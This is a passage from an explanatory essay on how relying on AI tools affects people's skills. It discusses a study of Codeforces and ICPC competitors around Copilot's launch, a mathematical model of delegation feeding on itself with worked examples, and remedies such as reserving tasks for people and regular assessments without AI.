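| 2015 to 2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |
| All users | −12.2 | −2.4 |

The later cut-off is the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among all users who had not reached the finals, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 across all users. This association was stronger for non-finalists who entered after Copilot's launch. None of the figures for finalists differed significantly from zero.

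The pattern was different at the ICPC finals. Among contestants who started competing after Copilot's launch, those whose practice moved further toward the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more for each standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8. This association fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it was significantly stronger than among contestants who had started before AI (p = 0.028). The result is based on only 67 people, and each score is for a team of three.

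Yao attributes both results to how people used AI. Some let it replace practice, while others kept working hard and used it for explanations, hints and checks. Both groups can use Codeforces, but few people who depend on AI get through qualifying rounds without it, so finalists who practise with AI would mostly be people who use it to learn. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who sought explanations learned more than those who delegated debugging.

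However, the signature may not measure AI use. It did not jump when ChatGPT appeared. When Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, those who entered just before Copilot practised much like those who entered just after it. The difference from the oldest group was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to provide a correct first answer. General changes in how people practise could explain these results. Yao argues that the signature doesn't simply reflect skill, because stronger programmers showed slightly less of it before AI was available.

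The comparison between finalists and other users is also fragile. Finalists were more likely to stop practising on Codeforces and so drop out of the analysis. When Yao included less active users, a stronger signature was associated with smaller gains among finalists too. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, who could protect them regardless of their AI use. Among the other users, those whose practice moved further toward the signature did not gain significantly less.

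Yao's evidence concerns slower growth in skill, not the loss of skills people already had. It suggests that people whose practice looks similar can get very different results, but it can't show which stage of the work anyone had delegated.

### How delegation could feed on itself

People may also delegate more over time, which would make early habits matter more than a short experiment suggests. The chess players in the three-month trial asked for the best move more and more often. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) modeled this process mathematically in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.

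The model follows two quantities. A person's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means performing as well as possible. The share of tasks the person delegates, p, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The AI has a fixed skill, a. Skill changes at the rate

s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is larger when people do more of the tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The second term represents decay, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill people have to lose. The number d sets how strong decay is compared with learning. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

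The share delegated changes at the rate

k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The squared terms measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. The person delegates more if the AI does better and less if they do better themselves. The number k sets how quickly the person adjusts.

Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, decay is 2 and the speed of adjustment is 3. A person begins with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30 percent of tasks. At that moment, skill is growing at the rate

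0.4 × 0.6 × [0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4] ≈ 0.043

and the share delegated is growing at the rate

3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × [0.36 − 0.25] ≈ 0.069

Both rise at first. Following the equations in small steps gives the results below, in which the units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Share delegated | Skill with AI | Skill if the person never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
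| 4 | 55% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.82 |

The person's skill peaks at about 0.43, when they delegate roughly 40 percent of tasks. It never reaches the AI's level, so the AI always seems the better choice. The person keeps delegating more, practises less and eventually loses the skill.

At first, AI improves the results. The average shortfall, measured by the squared terms, is about 0.33 with AI and 0.36 without it. But this advantage disappears before time 0.3, while the person's own skill is still rising. Someone who compared their work only with their earlier work could easily miss the problem.

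The opposite happens if the same person begins by delegating 10 percent of tasks. Their skill passes 0.5 while they still delegate less than 12 percent. They then do better than the AI, so they delegate less and continue to improve. For someone with a skill of 0.4, the tipping point between the two outcomes is a starting rate of about 24 percent.

For a person exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point has a simple formula:

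p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + d × a)

With an AI skill of 0.5 and decay of 2, this gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third of tasks. Raising the AI skill to 0.8 lowers the result to 0.2 / 1.8, or one ninth. A better AI also lowers the tipping point for people at any other skill level, because they have to improve more before delegating stops being worthwhile to them.

Delegation does less harm in the model if people hold it at a fixed level. Skill then settles at

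(1 − p) / (1 − p + d × p)

which is about 0.54 for someone who always delegates 30 percent and never more. That is above the AI's skill of 0.5, and above where the person started. In the earlier example, the person lost the skill because the share kept growing.

### How the model could be tested

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, so the model's percentages are not advice about how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi describe a possible test in which people would do many similar tasks over several weeks while researchers recorded how many they delegated. The researchers would also randomly choose some tasks to be done without AI, because people may otherwise keep only the easy ones for themselves. They could then estimate decay and the speed of adjustment, and therefore each person's tipping point.

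The model predicts that people on opposite sides of the tipping point will diverge in skill. For someone near that point, a short delay in getting AI could change the outcome. A more capable AI should lower the tipping point. Finding that early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who began equally skilled would count against the model.

Senior patent lawyers did better than their controls, and customer service agents kept some of their speed during outages. These results raise a problem for the basic model, in which a person who uses AI always has less skill later than they would have had without it. Huang and Vishnoi consider a version in which people also learn from the AI's output. Heavy users then end up more skilled than in the basic model, but some still become much less skilled than they would have been without AI. People who are better than the AI also fall towards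 its level, which may be too pessimistic about experts who learn by finding an AI's mistakes.

### Delegating one stage and keeping another

The basic model treats work as a single skill. Huang and Vishnoi also describe a version with two skills that fade at different rates. For example, a person's skill at drafting might fade more slowly than her ability to find errors. But both skills share one level of delegation, so this version can't represent an analyst who delegates drafting and still evaluates memos herself.

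A simple way to represent her is to give each stage its own fixed share of delegated tasks. Suppose decay is 2 for both stages, and she delegates 80 percent of her drafting but only 10 percent of evaluation. The earlier formula then gives

drafting: 0.2 / (0.2 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

evaluation: 0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82

If drafting does nothing to train judgment, a writer who delegates drafting to AI will become worse at it but remain a good judge of drafts. People who advise delegating execution usually expect this result. Bainbridge and McCloskey would object, since they thought people learn to judge work partly by doing it.

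Now suppose that half of the practice that builds evaluation comes from drafting. Her effective practice in evaluation falls to the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, and her skill settles at

0.55 / (0.55 + 2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.38

The share of evaluation she delegates has not changed, but her skill at it is less than half as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how much drafting trains judgment. The usual advice is sound if drafting trains judgment only slightly, but if the effect is large, she can lose her skill at evaluation, the stage she meant to keep.

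The link may depend on experience. In the patent trial, senior lawyers got better at reviewing after three months in which AI helped with their drafts, while juniors on average did not. A more direct test would randomly assign people to delegate only drafting, only evaluation, both or neither and, after several months, measure how well they do each stage without AI.

### Reserving tasks for people

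One remedy is to have people do some tasks that AI could do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose this in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, as part of a framework for dividing work between people and AI agents. They do not test whether it preserves skill.

Reserved tasks resemble the manual flying that some airlines encourage. In the model, they help by stopping the share delegated from growing. The person who started at 30 percent would no longer lose the skill if they always kept at least 70 percent of the tasks. But reserving half of the tasks would not be enough with the same numbers, because skill would settle at

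0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

which is below the starting level of 0.4.

The fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists also suggests that doing some work unaided may not be enough to maintain skill, though something other than AI may have caused the fall. No long experiment has randomly assigned people to do different amounts of work without AI, so employers have little basis for choosing how much to reserve.

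A gentler approach is to make delegation slightly more costly. In the model, adding a cost of 0.11 to each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 as attractive as one with a skill of 0.4, because

(1 − 0.5)² + 0.11 = (1 − 0.4)²

For the person with a skill of 0.4, the tipping point then rises from about 24 percent to 43 percent, so starting at 30 percent no longer leads to the loss of the skill. In an office, the extra effort might come from a rule that people write down their own answer before they ask for the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi also find that people are safer if they cut back on AI quickly when it does worse than they do. To do that, they need to keep doing some tasks alone so they can compare their work with the AI's.

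The choice of tasks to reserve for people matters as much as the number. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as code with formal checks, from those such as open-ended research, where supervision takes more resources. An analyst might therefore compare two evaluations of free fares herself, because she will have to judge such comparisons when AI makes them.

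Beginners probably need to do more of their work without AI than experts do. In the model, a person with less skill has a lower tipping point, and in the patent trial only the seniors showed a clear gain in unaided skill. A firm could have a new analyst write her first few memos without AI, then let her delegate more of the drafting once she can find errors reliably. Studies that delay access to AI could show whether this is worth the slower start.

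### Regular assessments without AI

Regular assessments without AI can show whether the practice from reserved tasks is working, which the tasks themselves don't show. There is fairly strong evidence that such assessments reveal something assisted work hides. Besides the patent trial, there is *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, in which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks, but there was no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions without it afterwards.

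Employers also lose information when applicants use AI. Yao cites experiments on hiring and start-up investment in which people judged applicants 4 to 9 percent less accurately when the applicants had access to ChatGPT.

There is less evidence that assessments preserve skill. Yao points out that contests without AI may select people who already use AI to learn, or may lead people to practise properly because they know a test is coming. His data can't distinguish between these explanations. If contests only select people, an assessment would help an employer choose whom to trust with difficult work, but it would not make anyone better at it.

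Expecting a test is not always enough to change behaviour, since many students in Bastani's study copied answers despite their graded exams. They may not have realised how little they were learning. Regular assessments could correct this misjudgement, provided people see their results and have time to practise what they got wrong.

The assessment also has to cover the stage of work where skill may have been gained or lost. A test of drafting, for example, would have missed the senior lawyers' gain in reviewing. Nordqvist suggests having employees explain the reasoning behind a draft, or review a prepared example before they consult the AI, but notes that the patent trial did not test whether either would help them learn.

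Every few months, a manager could prepare a memo for the analyst on a new transport question, with a few false figures and an important option left out. She would review it without AI, identify the errors and the missing option, and make her own recommendation. Separately, she would write a short memo from original sources. The manager could compare her results with her earlier ones and with those of colleagues who use less AI. If she still drafts well but catches fewer errors, she needs more practice in evaluation, and the office could reserve some of that work for her.
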